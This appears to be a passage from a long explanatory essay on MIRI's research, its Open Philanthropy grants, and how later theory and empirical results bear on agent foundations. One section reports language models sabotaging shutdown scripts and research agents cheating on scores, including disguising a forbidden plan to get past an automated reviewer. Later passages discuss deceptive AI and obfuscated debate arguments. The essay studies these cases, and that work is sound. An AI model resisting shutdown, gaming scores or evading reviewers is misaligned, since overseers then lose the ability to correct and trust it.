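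Soares's four forecasts show that he was not inventing excuses after the fact, though they are too few to show how good a forecaster he was. MIRI had told Open Philanthropy in advance that, without much more discussion than they had time for, reviewers were unlikely to be impressed whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress.

### How much should a poor review change our minds?

If MIRI was right about that, the reviews could not tell anyone very much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reviewers have a 70% chance of being unimpressed if MIRI has made real progress and a 90% chance if it hasn't. Somebody who starts out thinking that progress is 50% likely should then revise the estimate to

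$$\frac{0.5\times 0.7}{0.5\times 0.7+0.5\times 0.9}\approx 44\%$$

The drop from 50% to 44% is small because the reviewers would probably have been unimpressed whether or not there was progress. Under the same assumptions, reviewers have a 30% chance of being impressed if there is progress and a 10% chance if there isn't, so a good review would have changed the estimate much more, raising it from 50% to 75%.

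Several poor reviews are stronger evidence than one. If four reviewers formed their opinions independently and none was impressed, the estimate would fall to about 27%. But these reviewers were not independent in the relevant way, because if one missed the point due to a bad explanation from MIRI, the others probably did too.

Soares's forecasts suggest that reviews of particular papers are even weaker evidence. He believed that the work was progress but gave outside reviewers only an 8% chance of liking *Asymptotic Convergence*. By his account, then, there was a 92% chance that they would not call it good even if it was progress. If they were certain not to call it good when it was not progress, an unfavorable verdict would only lower a 50% estimate that it was progress to 48%.

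However, this reasoning depends on the 70% figure, which a critic need not accept. A group that had accomplished nothing could also correctly predict that reviewers would be unimpressed. A critic who thinks experts usually recognise good work might put the chance of their being unimpressed by real progress at only 40%, which would lower the estimate from 50% to 31%.

The lower number seems more appropriate for Dewey than for the outside reviewers. A professor who spends a few hours on one paper may well miss why anyone cares about it. Dewey had studied the agenda at length and talked with MIRI's staff many times, so he was much more likely to see a strong case for the work if there was one. Open Philanthropy's staff remained unconvinced after all this, and Dewey was still doubtful when he set out his own estimates in 2017.

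### Did MIRI send the wrong papers?

In an online discussion after the review, Soares blamed himself for part of the failure with Dewey. He said that Dewey had written up his understanding of the agenda midway through, and that the write-up revealed many misunderstandings. Dewey had asked which specific failure an AI would suffer if its programmers did not understand logical uncertainty. Soares tried to answer, but later thought he should have said that MIRI did not choose its problems by working backwards from particular failures.

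Soares also thought the papers were a poor test of MIRI's technical ability. He had chosen the results he considered most important, without trying to pick the ones most likely to impress an academic. He counted the two April papers as one result, because the important part was how they conflicted. To assess that, a reviewer would have had to judge how hard it was to notice the two requirements and see that the simple methods clashed. The reviewers mostly considered how hard the theorems were to prove once somebody had thought of them.

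MIRI also proposed its paper solving the grain of truth problem for review. Soares gave it at least a 40% chance of a "good" rating from outside reviewers, far more than he gave any of the other papers. He said Open Philanthropy left it out because it didn't meet other criteria. If he had wanted only to impress reviewers, he would have sent this paper and Critch's work on programs that cooperate by finding proofs. But he had few papers to choose from, because MIRI released only ten directly related to its technical agendas between January 2015 and March 2016.

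Soares thought there had been an honest misunderstanding. He had tried to warn Open Philanthropy that these papers contained little evidence about MIRI's technical output. He believed its staff had taken him to mean only that the outside reviews would be uninformative, so they still put considerable weight on the advisers' reviews of the same papers.

Gregory Lewis, who had been criticising MIRI's lack of tangible results for more than four years, was unpersuaded. He replied that doubts about the technical quality of MIRI's research were well known, so it was a surprising mistake to send anything other than the best papers by academic standards. He also found it hard to imagine a fairer review, because Dewey and Christiano had both worked with MIRI before and outside experts had read the papers. He thought it more likely that the research was not very good, or addressed the wrong problems,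 than that all these people had failed to understand it.

Lewis thought the review's comparison with a graduate student was harsh, since the reviewers had seen only a selection of MIRI's work. He was also less troubled by doubts about relevance, because nobody knew which research would turn out to matter for AI safety, and it seemed sensible to try several approaches. He was more worried that experts had found so much of the work unimpressive. He said MIRI's supporters were asking donors to trust that the experts would be persuaded with more time.

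Soares's explanation accounts well for the two April papers. He had told Open Philanthropy beforehand that they belonged together, and logical induction did grow out of the conflict between them. His explanation accounts less well for the doubts about relevance, because better theorems on the same topics would not have convinced an adviser that the topics mattered. Lewis was also right that an outsider can't give much credit for insights that nobody has yet turned into results. The best reply to him was logical induction, which MIRI was only just releasing in September 2016.

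### Half a million dollars

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000, about a quarter of MIRI's annual budget. It thought any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year would have been defensible. The grant was similar in size to what it expected to give good academic researchers in the field, though it did not think MIRI's research alone was worth that much.

Much of the case for the grant had little to do with the five submissions. Open Philanthropy credited MIRI with describing the problem of giving an AI the right goals as early as 2001, when few others were paying attention to it. It thought MIRI would bring more people into AI safety and add to the variety of ideas in the field. It also wanted to compensate MIRI's senior staff for the time they had spent on the review, and it was uncertain of its own assessment. But it worried that MIRI had little contact with academia and that MIRI's undiplomatic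 style had made some AI researchers more dismissive of the subject.

The size of the grant, $500,000, is therefore a poor measure of what the reviewers thought. Open Philanthropy stated that it was making the grant despite strong reservations about the research. It planned a deeper reassessment in two years, when renewal would probably require a clearer case for the relevance of the work, impressive results from MIRI's newer machine-learning agenda, or some other new benefit.

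### One enthusiastic reader

Open Philanthropy changed its mind sooner than that, and in October 2017 it awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years. It said it had received a very positive review of logical induction from a machine-learning researcher who was interested in AI safety. The machine-learning community generally regarded this researcher as outstanding, as did at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone similarly qualified who was as excited about MIRI's technical work.

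Open Philanthropy was still sceptical of the research, given the balance of its advisers' opinions. But it now had a stronger case that MIRI's work had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". A funder can reasonably support research that will probably fail, as long as success would be important enough. Open Philanthropy would not have given another laboratory a comparable grant based on one such review, but it already valued MIRI for other reasons. It had also made several more grants in AI safety by then, so it was less worried that a large grant to MIRI would look like a special endorsement.

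The earlier arithmetic helps explain why one review could matter so much. If experts are seldom impressed, even by real progress, an impressed expert is much stronger evidence for progress than an unimpressed one is against it.

But this holds only if Open Philanthropy would have given the same attention to whatever a particular reviewer said. Suppose it had instead asked ten researchers and looked for one enthusiast. At a 10% chance each, at least one would be impressed about 65% of the time even without any progress. With real progress, the figure would be about 97%. Finding an enthusiast among the ten would therefore raise the estimate from 50% to only about 60%, not 75%. Open Philanthropy did not say how many people it had asked about logical induction, and the reviewer is still anonymous, so outsiders can't tell how much weight to give the review.

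The review also did not resolve the main objection from 2016. The advisers had mostly doubted whether this kind of mathematics would make AI safer, and an outstanding researcher can show that the mathematics is impressive without settling that question. The new grant was consistent with those doubts, since Open Philanthropy was funding a chance of great value without claiming that it was likely.

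Lewis had meanwhile bet the researcher Carl Shulman $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review would not judge MIRI's research more favourably, with the money going to a charity of the winner's choice. Lewis lost, and Shulman chose MIRI to receive the money. Lewis concluded that MIRI was doing better than he had supposed.

The public bet was about the funder's next opinion of the research, not about whether the research was useful. The second review was more favourable than the first but still sceptical, which could easily happen because the first had been so negative.

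### Grants by committee

According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project*, the new grant of $1.25 million a year covered half of a conservative estimate of what MIRI could usefully spend, on the condition that MIRI raise the other half elsewhere. Open Philanthropy usually avoided providing more than half of an organisation's money, to keep it from depending too heavily on one funder.

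Open Philanthropy then made two larger commitments. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) records a two-year grant that totaled $2,652,500 after money was added that November. In 2020 Open Philanthropy recommended a further $7,703,750. Both times it said it saw the basic arguments for and against much as it had before, and that a committee had set the amount.

| Year | General support for MIRI | Period | Main basis for the amount |
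|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | One year | Staff judgement after the expert review |
| 2017 | $3,750,000 | Three years | One very positive review, and less concern about appearances |
| 2019 | $2,652,500 | Two years | Average of committee votes |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 | Two years | Average of committee votes |

These four grants total about $14.6 million. Open Philanthropy also gave MIRI $150,000 for a programme to retrain people for work on AI safety.

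Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* describes how the committee considered funding for several organisations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. A small group of staff and trusted outside advisers read material the organisations had submitted, discussed it, and voted on how to divide a fixed budget. Open Philanthropy then averaged the votes. If three members voted for $1 million, $2 million and $9 million, the organisation would get $4 million, a figure none of them chose, mainly because of the one high vote.

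Open Philanthropy adopted this method because it was very unsure how large such grants should be and felt it was not examining the recipients as closely as it ideally would. It also warned that other donors sometimes thought its investigations were more thorough than they were. It ended the committee in February 2022.

The 2020 grant was the largest MIRI had received. MIRI (2020) calculated that, with the rest of the 2019 grant, it would receive $4.38 million a year for two years. That was roughly 60% of its predicted budgets, above Open Philanthropy's usual limit of half. About $1.46 million was to come through a partnership with Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, but Open Philanthropy later ended the partnership and other funders supplied the money.

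The grant write-ups after 2016 mention only one new expert assessment of MIRI's research, the anonymous review of logical induction. Open Philanthropy's yearly support then roughly tripled between 2017 and 2020, although by its own account its view of the arguments hardly changed. The larger grants therefore don't show that experts had grown steadily more impressed with the research.

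## Does the theory apply to the AI systems that exist?

The advisers who read MIRI's papers in 2016 mostly doubted that this kind of mathematics would help with AI built by deep learning. In 2017 Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, explained his own doubts, with probabilities, in a post about highly reliable agent design. Results from the nine years since then provide evidence about his reasons.

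### Dewey's estimates

Dewey agreed with MIRI that AIXI and causal decision theory are unsatisfying accounts of how an AI should reason, and that some design mistakes would be catastrophic. He also agreed that we should be very worried about an advanced AI if nobody can describe what it is doing well enough to be confident in it. But he didn't expect MIRI's research to produce such a description.

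Dewey's main reason was the track record. He called MIRI's approach "complete axiomatic", meaning that researchers look for axioms that fully describe some part of good reasoning. He could not find a case where anyone had used such a description to predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system, or to design a system that avoided one. The nearest examples, AIXI and Solomonoff's predictor, had not been used this way, although two accomplished machine-learning researchers told him that AIXI inspired their work. He would have expected some early results to work for current systems if the approach were going to work for advanced ones. He said that successful attempts to apply such descriptions to real systems were most likely to change his mind.

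He also thought that a correct description could still be useless. For example, a neural network that predicts its inputs might be correctly described as an approximation of Solomonoff's predictor, but that description might not help anyone understand how the network works or how it could fail.

His other reason was that few AI researchers supported the work. He thought MIRI's unusual writing style and its position outside academia were unlikely to fully explain the lack of support, because academics had taken up other topics that MIRI proposed, such as corrigibility and how to specify values.

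| Question | Dewey's estimate |
|---|---|
| Will the work apply to advanced AI systems? | About 25% |
| Would a mature version significantly help people build aligned AI, if they did little other alignment research? | About 20% |
| Would it significantly help, given the other research people will do? | About 10% |

The last drop reflects his hopes for a rival approach. He wanted to train AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, and to check with people when a situation is unfamiliar. He thought it about 75% likely that other research of this sort was more promising. These are rough judgements, and he did not calculate one from another.

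Dewey thought a 10% chance was enough to justify supporting some of the work, because nobody else was likely to fund or do it. He wanted it to continue at roughly MIRI's existing size, so that people could find out if he was wrong.

Much of his 25% came from the possibility that advanced AI would look very different from the machine learning of 2017. The most capable systems today are still trained neural networks, which makes that possibility less likely. For the estimate to hold up, the theory would have to yield useful results about neural networks.

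### The replies

Soares had already explained in 2016 that MIRI did not intend to build AI out of theorem provers, and that a heuristic will probably fail if it approximates something that doesn't work. In the discussion under the post, he added an example from ordinary software. In the early 1970s, the designers of the C programming language chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length at the start. This seemingly small decision is still a major source of security flaws. Soares thought that similar choices early in the design of an AI could make it extremely difficult to align later. He did not expect the code to be free of bugs, and he thought most serious flaws would stop the system from working.

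The example shows that small early choices can cause serious problems. It is weaker support for theory, because programmers learned about this problem largely from using C.

Soares also thought AIXI was a poor test of whether basic theory helps. AIXI combines ideas that AI researchers already used, such as preferring simple hypotheses and searching through possible moves, so it adds little for someone who knows those ideas. He preferred the example of Bayesian probability, which machine-learning researchers use to justify and understand their methods. He hoped a theory of logical uncertainty would be useful in the same way.

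Another argument is that current systems are the wrong ones to look at. In his comments on the 2016 reviews, Soares wrote that a sufficiently advanced AI would be under pressure to correct irrationalities in its own reasoning. A safety measure that relies on the AI being irrational in some way may stop working once the AI corrects that irrationality. A theory of ideal reasoning might then describe future systems better than present ones, and a poor fit today would be weak evidence against it. But this also makes the theory hard to test before those systems arrive. Dewey's question about current systems is still the best test available, and several groups have since produced evidence on it.

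### What a capable agent must know

Researchers have long disagreed about whether an AI can become generally capable by trial and error without learning how its world works. Richens, Abel and two colleagues at Google DeepMind proved in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that any agent that is good at a wide enough range of long tasks must have learned a model of its environment, regardless of its design or training.

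They consider goals that consist of up to $n$ steps, such as reaching one place and then another. The agent's chance of achieving each goal must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. Let $P$ be the probability that a certain action in one situation leads to another. Somebody who can give the agent goals and watch what it does can then estimate $P$ with an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

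Suppose a lever opens a door 30% of the time. You tell the agent to pull it 100 times and let it choose between two goals: the door opens at most $r$ times, or it opens more than $r$ times. You set up the goals so that the agent's actions reveal which one it has chosen. A competent agent will choose "more than 10" if $r$ is 10 and "at most 50" if $r$ is 50. It switches when $r$ is about 30, so you can infer the probability from its choices without looking inside it.

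The estimate improves slowly as $n$ grows. For an event with a 50% probability and an agent with $\delta=0.1$, the error is at most about 0.105 when $n$ is 51, and about 0.0105 when $n$ is 5,001. The method fails for an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action. Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent can choose perfectly without revealing anything about these probabilities.

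They tested a version of the method on an agent in a randomly generated world with 20 states and five actions. The agent failed completely at some goals, so it did not meet the theorem's condition. They still recovered the world's probabilities with a low average error. As the agent became able to handle longer goals, the error shrank at about the rate the theorem predicts.

The theorem shows that the agent's behaviour contains the information, but not that the agent uses it to plan. It assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its world, though *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that do not, and to less general agents. The original theorem also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other. This rules out permanent mistakes, which are the ones that worry alignment researchers. It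 also assumes that the agent, like AIXI, is separate from its world.

Agent foundations researchers aim for this kind of result, but they did not produce this one. It builds on reinforcement learning research and resembles a 2024 theorem by Richens and Everitt about agents that adapt to changes in their environment. One citation is to John Wentworth, an agent foundations researcher who had discussed the weaknesses of a well-known 1970 theorem. That theorem supposedly showed that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it.

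Richens and colleagues suggest extracting models from capable agents to check whether the agents' plans are safe. They leave methods for doing this in worlds much larger than their 20-state one to future work.

### Beliefs inside language models

Another group used a theory of ideal prediction to forecast what they would find inside a neural network. One of their examples is a source that repeats the pattern 0, 1, R, where R is a random digit, either 0 or 1. A reader who starts at an unknown point has to work out their place in the pattern. If they read 0 and then 1, they know that R comes next, but if they read 1 and then 0, the next symbol is equally likely to be the pattern's 0 or its 1.

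In both cases, the next symbol has a 50% chance of being 1. But the symbol after that is certain to be 0 in the first case and has a 75% chance of being 1 in the second. A predictor that remembered only the odds for the next symbol would miss this difference. An ideal predictor therefore keeps track of a "belief state", the probability of being at each point in the pattern.

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict symbols from sources like this. One source had three hidden states, so a belief about it consists of three probabilities that add up to 1 and can be plotted as a point in a triangle. The theory predicted that an ideal predictor's beliefs would form a fractal. The fractal appeared when they fitted a simple linear map from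 the network's 64 internal values to the triangle. When they shuffled which belief went with which input, the points collapsed to the centre.

A different source produced two random digits and then a third that depended on both. The theory predicted that the network would distinguish between beliefs that give the same odds for the next symbol. Shai and colleagues found that distances between the network's internal states closely matched distances between the ideal beliefs, with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit. The R² was only 0.31 when they used distances between the next-symbol odds instead.

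These networks had trained on nothing else. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for the same thing in six openly available language models. They gave each model strings of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden sources, 30 of which they had designed for the study. They recovered the ideal beliefs from the models' internal values with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the source and model. They also edited the part of a model's internal state that seemed to hold the belief. The model's predictions stayed about as good when the edit preserved the right belief, and became much worse when it substituted an unrelated one. This is good evidence that the models use these beliefs.

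Balcells and colleagues chose sources that the models could predict well. The models' final predictions were also less impressive than their internal states. The main model's predictions were typically about as accurate as those of a simple method that uses only the last three to five letters.

A bigger gap is that people talk to chatbots in ordinary language, not random strings of F, Q and V. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports 13 candidates for similar structures in a model trained on ordinary text, but its evidence is preliminary and it leaves the question open.

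Alignment researchers helped do this work, and Shai's co-authors included people at Simplex and Timaeus. But the theory comes mainly from computational mechanics, which physicists developed to study the limits of prediction in chaotic systems. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) traces the idea of belief states to work in that field from 1989 and to control problems that Karl Åström studied in 1965. These belief states also involve only ordinary uncertainty about a hidden source, not the logical uncertainty that MIRI studied.

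### Training on random computation

Peter Bloem made the most direct use of an old ideal in *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025). Before choosing any data for a transformer to learn about, he trained it on random characters that he had passed through neural networks with random settings. The networks' output was partly predictable, so the transformer could learn from it.

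He explains the idea with two monkeys. A monkey at a typewriter would take an enormous time to produce the works of Shakespeare because it has to get every letter right. A monkey at a computer would produce them sooner because it only has to type a program that prints them. Solomonoff's predictor, which favours short programs, relies on the same principle. Earlier researchers had shown that a network trained on the output of random programs comes to approximate that predictor. Bloem derived related results using a slightly different theory.

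Without further training, Bloem's model predicted six simple datasets better than chance. On some of them it beat a standard method that counts which characters tend to follow the last few, and larger models did better. When Bloem then trained the model on real data, its early training helped it learn faster and generalise better.

Dewey had named Solomonoff's theory as a strong example of an ideal with no apparent application to real systems. Bloem's results are a modest application of it, though they improve prediction without making anything safer. They also don't draw specifically on MIRI's work, since Solomonoff's theory is decades older. An agent foundations researcher cited Bloem's paper in an online argument with a sceptic who wanted testable predictions about current systems. The researcher also reported correctly predicting that ordinary language models would be fairly good at predicting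 the output of random programs, but admitted that the connection was very loose.

The evidence therefore counts against Dewey's expectation that theories of ideal reasoning would explain little about neural networks. Shai and colleagues predicted a complicated pattern that a sceptic would have had no reason to expect. Dewey's doubts about MIRI's own research have held up better. None of these studies uses logical induction, reflective oracles or functional decision theory, and none fixes a safety problem in a real system.

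### Were the early warnings right?

Supporters can also point out that, before there were systems to test, theorists warned that capable agents would resist shutdown, gather resources they had no specific need for, and pursue their reward signal instead of what it was meant to encourage.

In 2025, Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI risks, tested whether language models would allow themselves to be shut down. It gave them a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that their computer was about to shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions told it to allow the shutdown, it still did so in seven runs. Researchers at Google DeepMind then repeated the test with instructions stating that the shutdown took priority over the maths, and the models they tried stopped resisting. Palisade later reported that some models,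 including Grok 4, resisted even when their instructions clearly told them not to interfere.

So the behaviour is real, but its cause is uncertain. A model may disable a shutdown script because it has worked out that it can't finish its task if it is turned off, because its training rewarded getting past obstacles, or because it misunderstood which instruction mattered more. The DeepMind result fits Thorstad's argument that an emphatic request to stop changes what an agent ought to do.

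The evidence on resources is weaker. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) studied ten failures, including "power seeking", which they defined as covert or harmful actions that bring a needless advantage. The model they tested for power seeking, Llama-3.2-3B, had plenty of room for improvement. But a model that small may be imitating how people in stories behave, without reasoning that power is useful for almost any goal.

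Their study provides better evidence about rewards. They used Claude Opus 4.8 agents as researchers and told them to raise a score. Of the 1,601 methods the agents proposed, 39 involved cheating. In 26 cases an agent resubmitted the same model in case random variation gave it a higher score. Others built training data that imitated the tests, or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the automated reviewer. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, which describes similar experiments at the research organisation Arcadia Impact, also reports that models sometimes cheat brazenly and that it is hard to predict when. Soares and Fallenstein had expected very effective AIXI-like agents to seize control of the reward channel. What these agents did was far less extreme, but they sometimes pursued the score at the expense of its purpose.

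The informal argument deserves most of the credit for these warnings. In 2010, Armstrong could explain in a few sentences why an AI would try to control the detonator, and predicting that o3 might edit a script didn't require a theorem. The theorems also rest on conditions that the tested models don't meet. Thornley's theorem, for example, requires an agent with orderly preferences, and Richens and colleagues note that most current systems fail the usual tests of rationality. Whether these models resist shutdown therefore doesn't confirm or refute the theorem.

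The formal work also contains more specific predictions. One is that an agent with utility indifference will take bad gambles and neglect its shutdown button. Researchers could check this by training such agents, but none of the tests described here involved doing this, so the most distinctive claims of the formal work remain untested in language models.

### Alignment research with a score

The study by Chen and colleagues also shows how differently empirical researchers measure progress. They measure each of their ten failures with three to five public tests. Training that raises a model's rate of honest answers from 60% to 90% closes 75% of the gap to a perfect score. They combine the results with a geometric mean, so a method that closes 80% of the gap on two tests and none of it on the third scores zero.

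Five agents worked on each failure at the same time for up to 48 hours. Each agent read about earlier methods, proposed a method, and trained a small model for about 30 minutes. It then received a score and tried again. A method failed if it clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model.

| Failure | Gap closed by the best method |
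|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% |
| Deception | 82% |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | 67% |
| Social bias | 60% |
| Privacy violation | 57% |
| Power seeking | 41% |
| Hallucination | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% |
| Sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief) | 26% |

The best methods also improved results on a test the agents never saw and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They did better in almost every case in open-ended conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

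Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. The people had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents found a better method than the people did for all seven failures they worked on, after an average of 6.4 hours. However, the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher.

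A donor who knows no mathematics can see from this table that the methods did better on deception than on sycophancy, and another laboratory can download the code and check the results. Agent foundations has no comparable measure of progress, and after more than a decade, theorists working on trust in successors can't say what fraction of that problem they have solved.

### Does success on present models carry over?

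Theorists object that these scores may be weak evidence about systems more capable than their makers. In his exchange with Dewey, Soares gave the example of an AI whose actual goal matches the intended one while the AI is weak but differs from it when the AI is strong. An AI might also learn what its makers want to see and behave well until it no longer needs their approval. Better test scores would not reveal either problem, and training on the tests might hide them.

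Dewey accepted that some failures would appear only in very capable systems. But he thought it more likely that at least some informative failures would appear early, and that researchers looking for them would notice. Researchers did notice such early failures in the shutdown tests and the cheating agents.

Chen and colleagues took a small step towards the harder case by asking Claude Sonnet 5 to create training data for a slightly more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, Sonnet's best solution had closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. This is encouraging, but the two models are close in ability, and people could still judge the results. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvements last through further reinforcement learning. They also point out that agents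 can't work on a failure until somebody builds a test for it, and that the most dangerous failures may be new or rare.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) explains why success on measurable tasks may not extend to research that only people can judge. If people select the work that looks best to them, the remaining mistakes will tend to be the ones they are worst at spotting. AI systems doing research may also make unfamiliar kinds of mistakes, or offer arguments that nobody can evaluate. Copies of one model are likely to share blind spots, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than agreement among people.

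Much of theoretical alignment research is work of this kind, so the success of automated researchers on scored tasks does not show that they could replace it. That success also does not show that the theory is useful. In an earlier study of automated researchers, Anthropic concluded that designing good evaluations was becoming the main bottleneck. Deciding what to measure is partly a conceptual problem, and clearer concepts of deception or corrigibility might help. But Chen and colleagues built their ten sets of tests from existing benchmarks and used no results from agent foundations.

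The theorists' objection also applies to their own work, because a theorem about ideal agents has to carry over to real systems, just as an experiment on a small model has to carry over to a larger one. The world-model theorem is easier to apply to real systems than most. It assumes only that an agent succeeds at long tasks, which engineers can measure, whereas Thornley's theorem depends on whether the agent's preferences are orderly, which is much harder to establish for a language model.

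## Do newer theory programmes set targets that can be checked?

Theorists can set targets that outsiders could check, even without a score like the one Chen and colleagues used. Researchers in four newer programmes have tried to do this, with mixed success. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) tries to calculate what a neural network will do from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Other theorists prove results about debates between AI systems. Researchers working on Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda seek performance guarantees for agents with incomplete models of the world. John Wentworth and David Lorell study when one mind's concepts can be translated into another's. A donor might reasonably ask of each programme whether an outsider could tell within two years that it was failing.

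### Estimating behaviour without running the network

ARC first became known for a problem called eliciting latent knowledge, which resembles Christiano's story about hacked cameras. An AI may correctly predict that footage of a bank will look normal even though it has worked out that a burglar has tampered with the camera. ARC wanted a training method that would get the AI to report the tampering. In early 2022 it offered prizes for ideas, received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, but nobody solved the problem.

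In *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center*, the blogger eregis (2025) thought the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) problem made sense as philosophy but had trouble turning it into experiments on current models. ARC has since adopted the narrower goal of beating random sampling at understanding a network's outputs. ARC says in *Competing with sampling* (2025) that this goal is more concrete than its earlier ones and that most of its recent progress came from adopting it.

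Sampling, which means running a network on many inputs and averaging the results, is a poor way to estimate the risk of rare disasters. If a model does something catastrophic on one input in a million, a test with 10,000 inputs has a 99% chance of missing it. ARC wants to estimate the risk from the weights instead, then train the model until the estimate is acceptably small.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls an estimate "mechanistic" if it never assumes that untested inputs resemble tested ones. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one of its researchers explains the idea with a puzzle about whole numbers. Each number up to $2^{30}$, about a billion, gets a score of +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the puzzle is to find the average score.

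Suppose you test 1,000 numbers at random, and 520 score +1 while 480 score −1. The sampling estimate of the average is 40/1,000, or 0.04. A mechanistic estimate could assume that the two scores are equally common and that one number's score is no guide to another's. The tested numbers then add 40 to the total and the rest are expected to add nothing, so the estimate is $40/2^{30}$, or about 0.00000004. The true average is very close to zero, so the mechanistic estimate is much better here, though it could have been much worse with a bad starting assumption.

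ARC's main result so far applies this approach to networks with random weights, which is how every network begins before training. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, take a simple kind of network, a multilayer perceptron or MLP, with particular weights $\theta$. They estimate its average output when the inputs $X$ follow a bell curve:

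$$E_{X\sim N(0,I)}\left[M_\theta(X)\right]$$

The algorithms start from the distribution of the inputs and, without running the network, work out layer by layer the average of each internal value, how the values vary together, and how far their distribution departs from a bell curve. These quantities are called cumulants. If the algorithm tracks cumulants up to order $K$, its squared error shrinks in proportion to $1/n^K$, where $n$ is the number of units in each layer. With $K=2$, for example, doubling $n$ cuts the squared error to a quarter.

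For a network of width $n$, sampling takes time proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ to reach a squared error of about $\varepsilon^2$. Wu and colleagues proved that their best algorithm takes time proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$, so it is faster than sampling when the network is wide enough. The theorem assumes a fixed number of layers, a small enough error, and units that apply a polynomial to their input. It doesn't give the width at which the algorithm becomes faster, so they also ran tests on networks with 256 units in each layer.

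| Hidden layers | Best algorithms compared with sampling, for the same amount of calculation |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 1,000 times more accurate (squared error) |
| 4 | About 10 to 100 times more accurate |
| 8 | Less accurate once $K$ reaches 4 |

The algorithm does especially well on rare events. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples, it estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%. Sampling with the same amount of computation does worse here than guessing zero. The theory also predicted that the error would stop shrinking as width increased if the algorithm left out two adjustments, and an experiment confirmed this.

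These results are solid, but they apply to untrained networks, which nobody would use. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares them to the base case of a proof by induction. The "inductive step" would be to update the estimate as training changes the network, which ARC expects to be much harder. The current algorithms start from bell curves and track small departures from them, but training can make particular large departures important. The algorithms also often take longer to run than sampling, because ARC has not optimised them for real hardware.

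ARC hopes to give the estimator "advice" that points out the structure that training added. It plans to collect this advice during training, because most cryptographers believe a finished program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody could efficiently learn how it works. But in *A Mike's-Eye View*, the ARC researcher admits that the group does not fully understand even one non-trivial example of structure and advice. He says that good toy examples would be a huge win and that "continued failure will be a huge red flag". Few theorists have named a sign of failure so plainly, although he did not set a date.

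If an estimator does badly on a trained network, ARC could still explain away the failure by saying that the estimator lacked the right advice. Wu and colleagues conjecture that a mechanistic method can match any other method of estimation, given a record of how the network came to be. For example, it could estimate, without running any games, how often one chess network beats another. Almost no single failure would refute such a broad claim. A claim that ARC can beat sampling on a particular trained network by a particular date would be much easier to judge.

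*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* describes a public contest, with at least $100,000 in prizes, to improve on ARC's algorithms for random networks. Trained networks are harder, and a similar contest for them would be a better test of the programme.

Even a perfect estimator would need a definition of the catastrophe whose probability it estimates. The ARC researcher thinks the most neglected part of the agenda is the question of what to align a model to. ARC also wants to detect when a model gets a good result for the wrong reasons, as in the burglar example, but nobody has stated that goal as a precise conjecture.

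### Proofs about debate

An asymptotic guarantee is a proof that a training process would produce a safe system given enough resources, such as training time and human judgements. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which also funded ARC's work on random networks, has sought such guarantees through debate. Its 2025 paper *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* outlines how debate could support a wider argument that an AI system is safe.

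Geoffrey Irving and others proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI whose work is too complicated for people to check. One AI defends a claim and another attacks part of the argument, then part of that part, until the remaining question is simple enough for a person to answer. Their proof that this works assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. In 2020, Beth Barnes described how a dishonest debater with limited computing power can build an "obfuscated argument", a long argument whose mistake is so well hidden that an equally capable opponent cannot find it.

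Jonah Brown-Cohen and others proposed a solution in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). The honest debater has to offer an argument that stays convincing when there is some doubt about each part. For example, a claim that some code works should rest on enough tests that no single one matters much. An honest debater with such an argument can always win, and an honest opponent can beat a dishonest debater on average.

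A protocol from October 2026 strengthens this result. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) consider a claim that is true if most of the papers on a subject are correct and support it. Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers meet both conditions. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so she is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Bob doesn't have to know which ones, because if he picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a one in four chance of picking one she is wrong about.

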